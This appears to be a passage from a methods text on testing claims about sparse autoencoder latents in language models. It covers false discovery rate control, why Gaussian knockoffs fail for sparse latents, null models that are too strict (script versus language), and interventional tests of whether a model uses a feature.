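Suppose the researchers use 999 draws and a target of 10%, and the 150th smallest p-value is 0.015 and no later one qualifies. Since $0.1\times150/1000=0.015$, they accept 150 latents and should expect up to about 15 to be false. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. This assumption might not hold for latents that respond to the same sentences.

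Another option allows for any such dependence. The researchers put the latents' scores on a common scale and, for each null draw, record only the highest score among all 1,000 latents. A latent passes at the 5% level if at most 4 of 99 such maxima equal or exceed its score. This limits the chance of even one false discovery, so fewer latents will usually pass.

Some of the 150 accepted latents might exceed the swapped null by only 0.01, so the researchers should decide beforehand how large a margin matters, following Serlin and Lapsley's good-enough principle.

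### Knockoffs and the distribution they assume

The knockoff test, which Enkhbayar applied to SAE latents in 2025, also controls the false discovery rate. It compares each latent with an artificial stand-in that has no information of its own about the label.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from a layer of Pythia 70M and trained one classifier to predict a review's sentiment from all the latents and knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight that the classifier gives to latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff, the score is

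$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j| .$$

A valid knockoff has to satisfy a swap condition, which means that exchanging any latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged. If a latent then adds nothing to what the other latents reveal about the label, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method accepts every latent with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest cutoff for which

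$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge\tau\}}\le 0.1 .$$

The cutoff for the 129 latents that passed was 0.158. At most 11 latents can have scored $-0.158$ or below, since 12 would have made the ratio $13/129$, which is just above 0.1.

The calculation is sound if the swap condition holds. Enkhbayar built the knockoffs with the formula

$$\tilde x=\mu+(I-S\Sigma^{-1})(x-\mu)+Lu,\qquad LL^\top=2S-S\Sigma^{-1}S,$$

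where $x$ holds a sentence's 512 latent values, $u$ is standard normal noise, and $S$ is a small multiple of the identity matrix. Each knockoff is thus partly a copy of the real latents and partly noise. For any data, this construction preserves means and covariances when latents and knockoffs change places. It preserves the whole distribution, as the swap condition requires, only if the latents are jointly Gaussian.

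SAE latents are not Gaussian, because so many of their values are exactly zero. Among the ten latents with the highest scores, one was active on only 5.2% of the inputs, and even the most active was zero on 26%. Their knockoffs contain continuous noise and are almost never exactly zero. Counting zeros is therefore enough to tell a latent from its knockoff, so swapping them changes the distribution and violates the exchangeability condition. The paper lists a guarantee with no normality assumption among its contributions, but its abstract correctly describes the guarantee as depending on a Gaussian model of the latents.

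Gaussian knockoffs can produce false discoveries. Suppose sentiment depends only on whether latent A is active, and latent B equals one exactly when A is active. B adds no information about sentiment beyond what A provides. But a linear classifier that uses A's activation strength will make mistakes, and B can correct them. B's Gaussian knockoff has the right correlation with A but not the same on-off pattern, so it helps the classifier less. B then gets a high score and passes. A knockoff that satisfied the swap condition would have to be identical to B, so B would have no advantage over it.

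The real error rate among the 129 latents could therefore be above or below 10%. One could check this by inventing labels that depend on a few known latents, running the method, and counting how many other latents it accepts. A better model of the latents would first determine which are active and then how strongly.

Even with perfect knockoffs, passing the test would give some support to a concept claim about sentiment. Latents from an untrained network could also pass, since they can respond to words such as "terrible", so the result would not support the learning claim. In the BERT experiment, random networks predicted sentiment about as well as the trained one.

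### When a null is too strong

Even a strict null can preserve what makes a feature meaningful, because words and their frequencies carry meaning. For example, a latent that is active on Chinese text would do just as well if researchers replaced every activation with its token's average, since Chinese characters identify the text almost perfectly. The test would not reject the null, even though the description "Chinese text" would correctly predict the latent's activity on new text.

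Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found this pattern in real models. They identified neurons and SAE latents that respond mainly to one language, then shuffled the words in every sentence and repeated the identification. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the two sets (the number in both divided by the number in either) often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Researchers who counted neurons and latents as language-specific only if they disappeared from the set after shuffling would wrongly dismiss most of the ones found for these languages.

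When Verma and colleagues rewrote the same sentences in the Latin alphabet, the overlap with the original sets was typically below 0.3. Most of these latents therefore seem to track a script rather than a language. Shuffling could not distinguish the two because it leaves the script unchanged.

The learning claim has the same problem. In the place-name experiment, the null systems kept Pythia's trained embeddings, which already contained much of the location information. A middle layer that did no better than this null could still carry geographical knowledge the network had learned, because the embeddings are part of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar warning about parts of speech. Layers that did no better than the random networks still contained part-of-speech information, much of which is available from the words themselves.

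In the worked example, the real latents scored 0.36 above chance. The swapped null accounts for 0.30 of this and context for the remaining 0.06. The 0.30 measures how well the latents detect topics through vocabulary, so it is not an error to subtract. That ability may be all someone needs to sort news stories.

Strict nulls are still useful for deciding how broad a description can be. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined latents that had seemed to track reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and data, between 30% and 78% of them had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens. If a supposed reasoning latent does no better than the token-average null, it may still be a good detector of words like "therefore". Researchers should then describe it as a word detector and drop the claim about reasoning.

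### Positive tests

A latent could beat all eight nulls and still depend on an aspect of context nobody had thought of. To support the claim that a latent has a particular meaning, researchers have to derive predictions from it that could turn out wrong.

To test the claim that a latent represents a concept, researchers can write some sentences that contain the concept without its likely substitutes, such as particular words, and others that contain a substitute without the concept. If a latent tracks law, it should be active in a sentence about two neighbours settling a dispute before a judge, even if the sentence contains none of the words in the latent's top examples. It should stay inactive when "court" refers to tennis. The researchers should fix the description and the expected results before they run the network, and someone who does not know the description should write some of the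 sentences.

To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completed the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked latents by how closely their activity was associated with the model's answers. Removing the top latent hardly changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but they found a similar pattern on prompts they had not used for selection, where removing latents chosen by the model's gradient had larger effects than removing latents chosen by correlation.

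Researchers also have to measure the right outcome of an intervention. Cagnetta and Acevedo removed long-lasting latents one at a time from a late layer and found that activations within the same stretch of text became 3 to 13% less similar. Removing a short-lived latent changed the similarity by at most 0.7%. But they measured similarity in the same activations they had edited, so the result shows that long-lasting latents contribute to the similarity but not whether later layers use them.

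To test whether the network uses the law latent, the researchers could remove it while the network reads about a trial. If the network uses the latent to represent the topic, its predictions of legal terms later in the text should get worse, and its predictions in a recipe should hardly change. Removing other latents that are equally active in the same sentences should worsen the predictions of legal terms less.
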